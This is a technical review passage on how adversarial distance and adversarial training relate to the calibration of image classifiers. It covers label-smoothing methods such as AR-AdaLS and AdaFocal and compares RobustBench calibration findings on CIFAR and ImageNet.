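A decisive experiment would compare images with the same confidence but different adversarial distances. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of its 0.95-confidence images that are far from the decision boundary, but only 70% of those close to it. Distance would then provide information about calibration that confidence does not. If the two rates are equal, the trend in ECE comes entirely from the mix of confidences in each distance group.

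### A test with confidence held fixed

The closest study to this experiment uses mild image changes instead of attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each test image in six ways, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and recorded how often the network's prediction stayed the same. They call this share label stability, a form of perturbation stability. Their 201 evaluations cover several families of networks on four datasets, three of natural images and one of retinal scans.

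They measured how well label stability separates right answers from wrong ones as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, label stability averaged 0.700, so less stable predictions were more often wrong, but confidence scored 0.876. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, label stability dropped to 0.508, which is no better than guessing. Adding label stability to a statistical model that already used confidence and margin improved the score by only 0.001.

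Kalita and Singh trace this to an inequality much like the Lipschitz bound on adversarial distance. A change can flip the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the scores)

The margin is already known from the unaltered image. Label stability can therefore tell us something new about correctness only if the scores of wrongly classified images move further than those of correctly classified images with the same margin. When they compared images with similar margins, the movement of the scores separated right from wrong with a score of 0.515. (They also report that the correlation between margin and label stability falls from an average of 0.55 to 0.07 once confidence is held fixed. This is weaker evidence, because margin and confidence are nearly the same thing and controlling for one will remove most of the other.)

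Adversarial distance may not be as redundant with confidence as label stability is. If it were, the trend that Qin and colleagues found would contain little beyond confidence. Blurring or rotating an image moves it in a more or less arbitrary direction, whereas an attack searches for the worst one, so an image can survive all six mild changes and still have an adversarial example right next to it. The high-confidence comparison also rests on few errors, about 15 among some 600 images in each run. And stability was no longer redundant when something had misled the network's confidence. Kalita and Singh mixed ordinary images with attacked ones, altered by at most 2/255 per pixel value. A measure combining label stability with changes in confidence scored 0.83 at telling them apart, against 0.37 for confidence, which means that the network was usually more confident about the attacked images.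 However, Qin and colleagues computed calibration and variance on unaltered test images, where Kalita and Singh found stability mostly redundant.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ten-group experiment. A repeat would be useful because correlations found on a few similar networks do not always hold across a wider selection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) re-tested several published claims about whole models. Adversarial robustness correlated with robustness to ordinary corruptions at 0.65 among models like those behind the original claim, but there was no significant correlation in a broad and diverse collection (p = 0.84). That comparison is between models, so it does not count against Qin and colleagues directly. However, their ten-group results cover only one convolutional design per dataset and no transformers, which have since become common in image classification.

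### Unusual images as a common cause

Eight months before the first version of the study, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) found in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* that easily attacked images are often outliers, examples that represent their class poorly. If so, adversarial distance might correlate with calibration and stability because all three depend on how unusual an image is.

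They did not begin with a definition of an outlier. They scored images in five ways and looked at whether the rankings agreed:

- adversarial distance, from the same kind of attack that Qin and colleagues later used
- retraining distance, the change in a network's output for an image after further training on separate data
- agreement among networks of different sizes trained on different parts of the data
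- the average confidence of those networks
- how much privacy protection the training could have before the network stopped classifying the image reliably (such protection adds noise that hides the influence of rare examples)

The five rankings correlated strongly on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Since adversarial distance is itself one of the five, the claim that easily attacked images are outliers is partly true by definition. A study with 400 human judges provides independent support. The judges looked at grids of nine images from one class and picked the best or the worst example. For MNIST, 25% of the choices for worst were among the tenth of images with the smallest adversarial distances, compared with 10% expected by chance. When 50 of the judges saw identical grids, agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best.

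Carlini and colleagues were surprised to find a very strong correlation between adversarial distance and retraining distance on the three smaller datasets. They presume that both measure an image's distance to the decision boundary, adversarial distance by moving the image and retraining distance by moving the boundary. This is early evidence that robustness is linked to stability, though not the kind of stability measured by run-to-run variance. They continued training an existing network instead of starting afresh because the randomness of a fresh start made the ranking of individual images unreliable. Qin and colleagues measured that randomness, but averaged it over groups of at least 1,000 images, which makes it much less of a problem.

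On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with confidence and with agreement between networks. Carlini and colleagues suggest that confidence is more informative there because the task is harder. On MNIST, networks give most images a probability of 0.999 or higher, even those with a wrong label, so confidence is hardly useful for ranking them. Controlling for confidence therefore matters most on ImageNet, where confidence and adversarial distance overlap most.

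Easily attacked images are not always badly calibrated. The digit 1 in MNIST is a clear exception. Networks classify it with very high confidence, yet a small change turns it into another digit. Handwritten 1s are also among the easiest digits to classify. A small change may be enough because a 1 is a single stroke, so few pixels need to change. If the network is nearly always right about 1s, these images are well calibrated even though they are easy to attack, and they are not easy to attack because they are unusual.

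Other disagreements between the measures suggest how outliers could damage calibration. Carlini and colleagues looked for training images that the networks classified confidently and agreed on, even though the images lay close to the decision boundary and networks trained with privacy protection tended to get them wrong. One was a Fashion-MNIST image labelled "shirt" that looks like a dress. They call such images memorized exceptions because a network can become confident about them only by learning them individually. About a tenth of the 5,000 most easily attacked training images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST met these criteria. A network that has memorized a dress labelled "shirt" may well be confidently wrong about a similar dress in the test set.

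Many of the outliers in those two datasets were ambiguous, and several had the wrong label. Labelling errors in a test set would make even a good network appear overconfident. If a picture of a boot is labelled "sneaker" and the network predicts "boot" with confidence 0.98, the evaluation counts this as a confident mistake. Ten such pictures in a group of 1,000 lower the group's measured accuracy by one percentage point without affecting its average confidence. If mislabelled pictures are concentrated among the easily attacked images, some of the miscalibration there comes from the labels rather than the network. Checking the labels in the lowest groups by hand would show how much.

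Carlini and colleagues also tested how training data affects robustness by training networks on sets of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on well-represented images were about twice as robust as those trained on outliers, while on MNIST there was no significant difference. Unusual training images can therefore bring the boundary closer. The researchers measured only accuracy and adversarial distance, so their experiment doesn't show whether such images also worsen calibration. Qin and colleagues addressed calibration more directly by changing the training labels of easily attacked images so that the network would learn to be less confident about them.

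## Using attack difficulty to improve calibration

If a network is most overconfident about easily attacked images, engineers can train it to be less confident about those images specifically. Qin and colleagues' training method, adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing (AR-AdaLS), uses this idea. It changes only the labels of the training images.

### Ten groups, each with its own labels

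In ordinary training, the label of a cat photograph is a probability of 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. The loss keeps falling as the network's confidence approaches 1, however blurred or odd the photograph. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of that certainty and spreads it evenly over all Z classes. The correct class then has the target probability

q = 1 − ε + ε/Z

and every other class has ε/Z. With ten classes and ε = 0.02, the target is 0.982 for "cat" and 0.002 for each of the others, and the network gains nothing by going beyond 0.982.

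Plain label smoothing uses the same ε for every image, which works poorly if some images have more overconfident predictions than others. Suppose a network is overconfident by 0.20 on half of its images and well calibrated on the rest. Lowering its confidence by 0.10 on every image leaves the first half overconfident by 0.10 and makes the second half underconfident by 0.10.

AR-AdaLS gives each level of attack difficulty its own ε:

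1. Train a standard network and attack it on every training and validation image to find the adversarial distances.
2. Rank the training images by distance and split them into ten equal groups, then do the same with the validation images. On CIFAR-10 each group has 4,500 training images and 500 validation images.
3. Start training a new network with q = 1 (an ordinary, certain label) in every group.
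4. After each epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, measure confidence and accuracy in each validation group and adjust q for the training group of the same rank.

The adjustment for group r is

qᵣ ← qᵣ − α × (confidenceᵣ − accuracyᵣ)

where α sets the step size. The result has to stay above 1/Z and cannot exceed 1, and it gives the new smoothing strength, εᵣ = (1 − qᵣ) × Z/(Z − 1). The gap has to come from validation images because a network ends up classifying nearly all of its training images correctly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to new ones.

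Suppose the most easily attacked group on CIFAR-10 has a validation confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60 after the first epoch. Qin and colleagues used α = 0.005 for CIFAR-10, so q falls from 1 to 1 − 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.999, and ε becomes 0.0011. This change is tiny, but a constant gap of 0.20 would lower q to 0.80 over the 200 epochs of training. Normally the gap should narrow as the labels soften, and q then settles. If the group becomes underconfident, q rises again, but never above 1, so the method cannot help a group that is underconfident even with ordinary labels.

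### How much the grouping adds

The most informative baseline is the same procedure with a single group, which adjusts one q for all images and ignores adversarial distance. Ten random groups would behave similarly, since each would have roughly the same gap. Any advantage of AR-AdaLS over the single-group baseline therefore suggests that distance provides useful information. The table gives ECE on unaltered test images in units of 0.01, so 2.49 means 0.0249.

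| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| One adaptive group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |

AR-AdaLS has the lowest ECE on both datasets, but most of its improvement over standard training comes from adaptive smoothing, not from grouping examples by distance. On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing with a single group accounts for 1.26 of the 1.85 reduction in ECE, and grouping by distance adds the other 0.59. On CIFAR-100, grouping contributes only 0.38 of 3.84. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 0.4 in the same units. Testing both methods on the same images cancels part of that error, but 0.38 is still a small difference to draw conclusions from. Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining or attacks, nearly matches AR-AdaLS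 on CIFAR-10 but is much worse on CIFAR-100.

The grouping matters more on corrupted images. Qin and colleagues tested networks trained on clean images on pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage, using 19 types of corruption for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet at five intensities. Averaged over types and intensities, their results (also in units of 0.01) are:

| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | Variance, CIFAR-10 | Variance, ImageNet |
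|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.7 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Plain label smoothing | 10.1 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| One adaptive group | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| AR-AdaLS | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Ensemble of five standard networks | 6.5 | 4.2 | | |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, grouping by distance lowers ECE from 9.6 to 6.4. The single-network methods had similar accuracy, and all the smoothing methods had low ECE on clean images, so AR-AdaLS did not improve calibration simply by lowering confidence everywhere. Qin and colleagues reason that easily attacked training images are often outliers, and that a network that has learned to be less confident on outliers will also be less confident on corrupted images. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

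In some comparisons, mixup or an ensemble has a lower ECE than AR-AdaLS. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and an ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10, one AR-AdaLS network matches an ensemble of five standard networks with a fifth of the computation per prediction. On corrupted ImageNet, the ensemble is clearly better, with an ECE of 8.3 at the highest corruption intensity, compared with 12.9 for AR-AdaLS.

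Combining the two approaches can make calibration worse. Averaging networks that disagree raises accuracy and lowers confidence, which helps if the networks are overconfident but makes well-calibrated ones underconfident. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaging five AR-AdaLS networks raised ECE from 2.6 to 4.2. Qin and colleagues avoided this by computing the gap between confidence and accuracy from the averaged prediction during training and giving all five networks the same softened labels. This lowered ECE at that intensity to 2.0, and the average over all five intensities was 4.4. But an ensemble trained with plain label smoothing, which needs no attacks, averaged 4.6 and was slightly better at the two highest intensities.

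Finding the distances may take over seven times as much computation as training the network, because each attack can take 1,500 steps per image, while 200 epochs of training process an image 200 times. The distances are also measured on the first network, so the ranking may be out of date for the second. In the 2020 version of the paper, Qin and colleagues judged these precomputed distances good enough. In the 2021 version, they compared them with distances recomputed after epochs 65 and 130, and used the recomputed ones for the clean-image results above. The corrupted CIFAR-10 results come from a smaller network and precomputed distances, so the two tables cover slightly different methods. On corrupted CIFAR-100, temperature scaling slightly beat the version with precomputed distances.

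AR-AdaLS also had the lowest run-to-run variance on both corrupted datasets, about half that of standard training on CIFAR-10. But softer predictions have lower variance even if retraining changes just as many answers, as in the constructed classifier. Measuring churn would show whether AR-AdaLS makes the answers themselves more stable.

### Other ways to sort the images

The update rule does not require adversarial distance. Qin and colleagues note in a footnote that engineers could easily group the data by other attributes, and several later methods adjust training to the difficulty of each image.

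Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, measured difficulty with a separate network, CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. They passed each training image through CLIP and recorded how far its features lay from the average for its class, compared with the average for all images. An image far from its own class and close to the general average counts as difficult. In training they added a reward for spreading probability over several classes, and made it larger for difficult images:

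loss = −log p(correct class) − α × difficulty × entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. With the same reward for every image, a 34-layer network had an ECE of 3.20 on CIFAR-10, 4.09 on CIFAR-100 and 3.72 on ImageNet. Weighting the reward by difficulty lowered these to 1.21, 3.41 and 1.60.

The pattern is similar to that of AR-AdaLS. Weighting by difficulty cut ECE by 62% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100, relative to uniform treatment. Grouping by adversarial distance cut it by 48% and 14%. The networks and baselines differ, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the two measures, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from separating easy images from hard ones, whichever measure is used.

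Cui and colleagues also compared several measures of difficulty, but not adversarial distance. On ImageNet, two simpler distances in CLIP's feature space gave ECEs of 2.24 and 2.13, compared with 1.61 for their own measure. Even each image's training loss, taken from a network trained only on ImageNet, worked better than uniform weighting. An earlier method, which ranks images by how often the network classified them correctly during training, did better than theirs on CIFAR-10 (0.96 against 1.21) but worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The best measure of difficulty may depend on the dataset.

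The closest relative of AR-AdaLS sorts by predicted probability. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, used the same kind of feedback from validation images, but applied it to focal loss instead of the labels:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and a larger γ generally weakens the push towards certainty. After every epoch, the method divides the validation images into 15 groups by confidence and multiplies each group's γ by exp(confidence − accuracy). If a group's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.20, its γ rises by 22%. Each training image uses the γ of the group its current probability falls into, so the sorting requires no attacks. When a group remains underconfident, the method switches to a loss that pushes confidence up, which AR-AdaLS cannot do.

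Qin and colleagues had rejected sorting training images by confidence because of overfitting, but Ghosh and colleagues show that sorting by probability can work, at least if the loss limits confidence from the start and the groups change during training. On a wide residual network, AdaFocal reached an ECE of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 1.95 on CIFAR-100. AR-AdaLS reached 0.64 and 2.27 on a similar but not identical network. The similarity is only suggestive, because AdaFocal started from much worse calibration (an ECE of 14.83 on CIFAR-100 with the standard loss) and the two papers group predictions differently to compute ECE.

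Other researchers base the amount of smoothing on people's judgements. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning*, used either the model's confidence or that of human annotators and report better calibration with both. *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022) proposes basing it on how much annotators agreed about a tissue image, or on a first model's confidence where only one annotation exists. Annotator disagreement has an advantage over adversarial distance because it bears directly on how certain anyone should be about the label. *Selective Learning* (2024) criticizes uniform smoothing for ignoring how hard each example is. *FedLAS* (2026) sets the smoothing from the size of the network's internal features, and cites a proof that many advanced calibration methods amount to label smoothing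 with a different strength for each example.

No published study appears to compare adversarial distance with any of these measures on the same network. A simple experiment would be to run AR-AdaLS several times, changing only the variable used to sort the images. If sorting by a first network's confidence on held-out images, or by distance in CLIP's feature space, gave the same ECE as sorting by adversarial distance, there would be little reason to run the attacks.

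### A grouping variable is not a cause

Unlike the correlation in the ten groups, AR-AdaLS is an intervention, but Qin and colleagues changed the labels. They used adversarial distance only to decide which images received which labels. The results are good evidence that distance helps to find the images on which a network is overconfident, but they do not show that making those images harder to attack would improve calibration.

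Suppose the inputs of the constructed classifier with steep confidence are divided into ten groups by distance to the boundary. Replacing the confidence in each group with that group's accuracy reduces ECE from 0.181 to zero, but robust accuracy does not change because the boundary has not moved. Retraining a deep network with softer labels probably moves its boundaries somewhat, but AR-AdaLS trains only on clean images and has no step designed to move them farther from the inputs. A test of the causal claim would have to increase the distances without changing the labels, and then measure ECE.

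Confidence-calibrated adversarial training comes nearer to this, although it changes labels too. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, train on batches that are half clean and half attacked. The clean images keep their certain labels. The labels of the attacked images fade towards equal probabilities for all classes as the change δ grows, and the correct class keeps the weight

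λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

where ε is now the attack budget, and the remaining 1 − λ is spread evenly over all classes. With ρ = 10, an attack that uses a tenth of the budget leaves λ at 0.35, and one that uses half leaves it at 0.001. AR-AdaLS softens a label according to how far an image would have to move before the answer changed, whereas this method softens it according to how far the image has already moved.

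The trained network rejects any input that it classifies with confidence below a threshold, so it doesn't have to classify attacked images correctly. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. An attack succeeds only if it produces a wrong answer with enough confidence to avoid rejection. The networks were trained only on attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, but they also became more robust to attacks that use other distance measures.

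In Qin and colleagues' comparison on clean images, this method had an ECE of 2.37 on CIFAR-10 and 7.95 on CIFAR-100, against 2.49 and 6.11 for standard training. Calibration was therefore almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The "calibrated" in the method's name means that confidence falls as an attack moves the image, not that it matches accuracy on ordinary images. The clean half of each batch keeps fully certain labels, so training does not directly discourage overconfidence on difficult clean images. The result is a limited counterexample to the idea that any defence against attacks improves calibration, because this method defends by having the network abstain. Standard adversarial training instead requires correct, high-confidence answers on attacked images.

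## Whether adversarially trained models are better calibrated

Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, even on clean images, although their training rewards confident answers on attacked images. Two studies of largely the same public networks give compatible accounts of confidence but conflicting ECE figures. Croce and colleagues, who run the RobustBench leaderboard, found that most robust networks were underconfident and had a higher ECE than a standard network. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that robust networks were less overconfident and had a much lower average ECE.

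### Underconfidence on the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and colleagues computed ECE on CIFAR-10 for a large set of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel value. The average was 21%, compared with 4% for a standard network. They then tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 on each network and kept the one that gave the lowest ECE. For most robust networks the best temperature was below one, which raises confidence, so these networks had been underconfident. Only the standard network and one robust network, trained to maximize its margin, were overconfident. Temperature scaling greatly narrowed the gap in ECE between robust and standard networks but did not close it.

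A rough calculation shows the size of the correction. The robust networks are right on about 87% of clean images, so an ECE of 21% that comes from underconfidence implies a mean confidence of about 0.66. Suppose that on every image the leading class beats nine equal rivals by the same lead Δ. Its confidence is then

exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 9)

which is 0.66 for a lead of 2.86 and 0.87 for a lead of 4.10. The temperature that turns the first into the second is 2.86/4.10, or 0.70.

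The highest ECE was 70%, for a network that is right on 85% of images, which implies a mean confidence of only about 0.15. The cause is probably its architecture. The network normalizes its internal features and the weights of its last layer, so each score is the cosine of an angle. Unless the network scales up these cosines, the scores stay between −1 and 1, and its confidence can't exceed 0.45 with ten classes. Grabinski and colleagues also trained the same architecture without adversarial training, and it too had unusually low confidence. Leaving the network with the 70% ECE out of the set of about 40 would lower the 21% average by little more than a percentage point.

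In Croce and colleagues' detailed results, most ℓ2 networks, which are trained against attacks that limit the straight-line length of the change, were also underconfident and worse calibrated than the standard network, both before and after rescaling. One had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the standard network. A different one was better calibrated than the standard network after rescaling, with 1.00% against 1.11%, but this difference is negligible on 10,000 test images. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's, which is that robust ℓ2 models can be better calibrated by default and that rescaling removes the advantage.

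The ℓ2 budget is also much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74, about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This may partly explain why some ℓ2 networks stay close to ordinary calibration.

When a network is accurate, underconfidence can also raise ECE more than overconfidence can. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate, but with ten classes it can fall as low as 0.1.

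| Accuracy | Largest possible overconfidence | Largest possible underconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 87% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The standard network is right on 94.78% of images, so overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 5.22%. Its actual ECE is 3.71%. If it is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is 98.5%, and it makes about 3.5 times as many errors as that confidence implies. The average robust network's confidence implies a 34% error rate, 2.6 times its actual rate of 13%. The standard network is therefore much better calibrated by the difference between confidence and accuracy, but slightly worse by the ratio of expected to actual errors. An engineer who used confidence to decide which answers a person should check would miss errors with the standard network and check too many correct answers with the robust one.

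### Less confident when wrong

Grabinski and colleagues use "overconfidence" in a different sense. They define it as the mean confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the mean of 1 − confidence on right answers:

o = average of confidence, over wrong answers
 
u = average of (1 − confidence), over right answers

They compared 71 robust networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet) with standard networks of the same architectures. They tested the networks on clean images and under two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps and is commonly used in adversarial training, so many of the robust networks had been trained on it. Squares makes random changes without using the gradient, and none of the robust networks had been trained on it. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident in this sense, including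 on 19 types of corrupted image.

The paired networks differ in more than adversarial training. Some robust networks were trained on extra data that the standard ones never received. In 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network is more accurate on clean images, in one case with 92.2% accuracy against 87.9% for the standard network. Extra data and different training recipes may therefore explain some of the difference in confidence.

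The two definitions lead back to ordinary calibration through a simple identity:

mean confidence − accuracy = o × error rate − u × accuracy

Lower confidence reduces o but raises u, and an accurate network gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Two hypothetical networks, with figures close to those on the leaderboard, illustrate this.

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.87 |
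| Mean confidence when right | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence when wrong (o) | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Mean confidence overall | 0.978 | 0.664 |
| Mean confidence − accuracy | +0.028 | −0.206 |

The robust network is much less confident in its mistakes. But its confidence is too low on the 87% of answers it gets right, and its ECE must be at least 0.206, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap. Both studies could describe this pair correctly, one by calling the robust network less overconfident and the other by calling it underconfident and worse calibrated.

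Ideally, according to Grabinski and colleagues, o and u would both be zero. That is a different goal from calibration. If a calibrated network gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, twenty of them should be wrong, and its mean confidence on those twenty is still 0.8. The constructed classifier with three confidence functions makes the difference exact. For the matched version, the confidence c is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1, and an answer is wrong with probability 1 − c, so

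o = average of c(1 − c) / average of (1 − c) = (1/6) / (1/4) = 0.67

| Version | Mean confidence when wrong (o) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.67 | 0 |
| Steep | 0.88 | 0.181 |
| Shallow | 0.58 | 0.130 |

The shallow version is the least overconfident by this definition, but only the matched version is perfectly calibrated. Correcting underconfidence also makes o worse. A temperature below one raises the confidence of every answer, including the wrong ones, so the correction that most RobustBench networks need would reduce the advantage that Grabinski and colleagues measured. A fairer comparison would rescale both networks in each pair first.

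Grabinski and colleagues note in their published paper that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data. In a workshop version from the same year, they had concluded that adversarial training provides better calibrated models.

### An average ECE that is too high

The strongest apparent evidence for better calibration is the average ECE that Grabinski and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

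| Networks | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The clean value of 0.67 for standard networks cannot be an ordinary ECE if they are overconfident. These networks average 92% accuracy, so overconfidence in every group would produce an average ECE of at most 0.08. Underconfidence could produce a value of 0.67, but only if mean confidence were about 0.4 or lower, and Grabinski and colleagues describe the standard networks as highly confident in all their predictions. The Squares value is also too high to result from overconfidence, which could be at most 0.35 because standard networks kept roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under that attack. Only the PGD value is plausible, since accuracy under that attack was below 20%.

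The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent p:

ECEₚ = (average of |confidence − accuracy at that confidence|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, ECEₚ is the usual measure, and larger values of p give more weight to large gaps. The exponent alone is unlikely to explain a value of 0.67. No gap exceeds 1, so if a network is overconfident throughout, its ECEₚ is at most its error rate to the power 1/p. At 95% accuracy, this limit is 0.22 for p = 2, and reaching 0.67 would take p above 7. When p is very large, ECEₚ approaches the single largest gap, which may come from a group of only a few images.

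The standard row might instead contain the mean confidence on wrong answers. That mean can stay near 0.67 while accuracy falls from 92% to below 20%, whereas an ordinary ECE would rise steeply if the network remained confident. The paper also describes its chart of CIFAR-10 ECE as showing a decrease in overconfidence, which fits this explanation. But the explanation fits the robust row poorly. That row's average of 0.19 is barely above 0.1, the lowest confidence a ten-class network can have in its answer, and it is close to the ordinary ECE of 0.21 that Croce and colleagues found for similar networks. If it is an ordinary ECE, it suggests that the robust networks are underconfident, since overconfidence could contribute at most 0.13 at their average accuracy.

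The paper doesn't give the exponent or the number of confidence groups used to compute these averages, so the source of the 0.67 is unclear. The table is therefore not evidence that adversarial training improves calibration.

The other datasets give little support either. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE of 0.31 for standard networks and 0.30 for robust ones, a tiny difference compared with the standard deviations between networks of 0.13 and 0.17. The 0.31 is also slightly above 0.27, the highest ECE that overconfidence alone could produce at those networks' accuracy. On ImageNet the robust networks had lower ECE, but there were only five of them, which they consider too few to generalize from. If something went wrong in the CIFAR-10 calculation, it may have affected the ImageNet results too.

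### ECE when most answers are wrong

Attacks also make ECE harder to compare between networks, because they leave some networks with very few right answers. If every answer is wrong, the accuracy of every confidence group is zero and ECE equals mean confidence. Comparing the ECE of two such networks shows only which one is less confident. Grabinski and colleagues therefore warn that ECE is hard to interpret below 50% accuracy.

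A network can even have a low ECE when it is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose a network under attack is right on 10% of images, with confidence 0.21 when it is right and 0.26 when it is wrong. If confidence is divided into 15 groups of equal width, both values fall in the group from 0.200 to 0.267. Mean confidence in that group is 0.255 and accuracy is 0.10, so the ECE is 15.5%. That is better than the robust networks' average of 21% on clean images, although this network is wrong on 90% of images.

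On CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD, the standard networks were right 6% to 14% of the time and the robust ones 22% to 36%, but the robust networks had a slightly higher average ECE (0.23 against 0.22). Grabinski and colleagues write in the table's caption that robust models had significantly lower ECE on all samples, which does not hold for these averages. They do say that ECE is not meaningful for the standard networks in this case.

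The 50% threshold is a rule of thumb, since the formula doesn't change there. As accuracy falls, the maximum possible overconfidence grows and the maximum possible underconfidence shrinks. Two networks with the same ECE but different accuracies can therefore have very different problems, so it helps to report mean confidence and accuracy alongside ECE.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

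Confidence can be useful without being calibrated, as long as it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Like Kalita and Singh, Grabinski and colleagues measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). They list the scores for six CIFAR-10 networks.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | Standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
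| 18-layer residual | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 18-layer residual | Adversarial, modified downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 28-layer wide residual | Standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 28-layer wide residual | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 28-layer wide residual | Adversarial, learnable activations | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On clean images, the standard network of each architecture scores slightly higher than the others, and robust and standard models performed very similarly across all the CIFAR networks. They differ clearly under PGD. A score of 0.09 means that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one in about nine out of ten comparisons. This is roughly the expected result of such an attack on an undefended network, because the attack keeps raising the loss after the answer has flipped, which increases confidence in the wrong class. It also removes much of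 the network's confidence in the right class on the few images the network still classifies correctly.

The evidence for Squares, the unfamiliar attack, is less consistent. The robust networks in the table score higher under it, and in the analysis of the average curves, robust models also predict their errors better. But the paper concludes in its discussion that robust and standard networks detect errors equally well on clean images, corrupted images and Squares attacks, and takes this as a sign that adversarial training overfits to the attacks it has seen. On images whose colours or contrast had been altered, for example by adding fog or changing the brightness, the robust networks were worse than the standard ones at telling their correct predictions from their incorrect ones.

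A related test compares a network's confidence in its right answers on clean images with its confidence in its wrong answers on attacked ones. A high score means that a confidence threshold could reject many attacked images. With PGD, this worked for robust networks but failed completely for standard ones. The two kinds of network scored almost the same with Squares.

These scores depend only on the order of the confidences, so they do not measure calibration. A network that reports 0.99 for right answers and 0.98 for wrong ones gets the same perfect score as one that reports 0.6 and 0.2. With two classes, temperature scaling changes calibration but not the score, though with more classes it can reorder some images by confidence. The results therefore support treating a robust network's low confidence as a warning of error under a familiar attack, but an engineer who needs the confidence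 to match the network's accuracy would still have to rescale it.

The modified networks in the table also show that adversarial training alone does not determine the pattern of confidence. The version with modified downsampling, which filters the image features before shrinking them, had high confidence when right and lower confidence when wrong. The same was true of learnable activations, which replace the fixed non-linear steps between layers, but only one network on the leaderboard used them. Ordinary adversarially trained networks had much more widely spread confidences.

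### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarially trained networks may be underconfident on clean images because they are trained on harder ones. The training loss is lowest when a network's confidence matches its accuracy on attacked images. If an attack succeeds on a third of the images of a certain kind, the best confidence for them is about two thirds. Each clean image is within the attack budget of its attacked version, so a network whose output changes slowly will give both similar confidence, although it is right far more often on the clean one. Consistent with this, the rough mean confidence of 0.66 lies between the clean and attacked accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, which are right on about 87% of clean images and 41% to 67% of attacked ones.

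Croce and colleagues found some support for the assumption that the output changes slowly. They estimated local Lipschitz constants around 256 images by searching near each one for the two inputs whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between them. Among networks with the same 28-layer architecture, the standard network was the least smooth at every layer. Chiron and colleagues showed with their capped networks that a small Lipschitz constant can produce underconfidence even without adversarial training.

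The exception on the leaderboard, an overconfident network, also fits this explanation. Its training adapts the attack budget to each image instead of using a fixed one, so it may require less robustness on images close to the decision boundary. But the network has the lowest robust accuracy of the 49 CIFAR-10 networks (41%), and weaker robustness could explain its higher confidence equally well.

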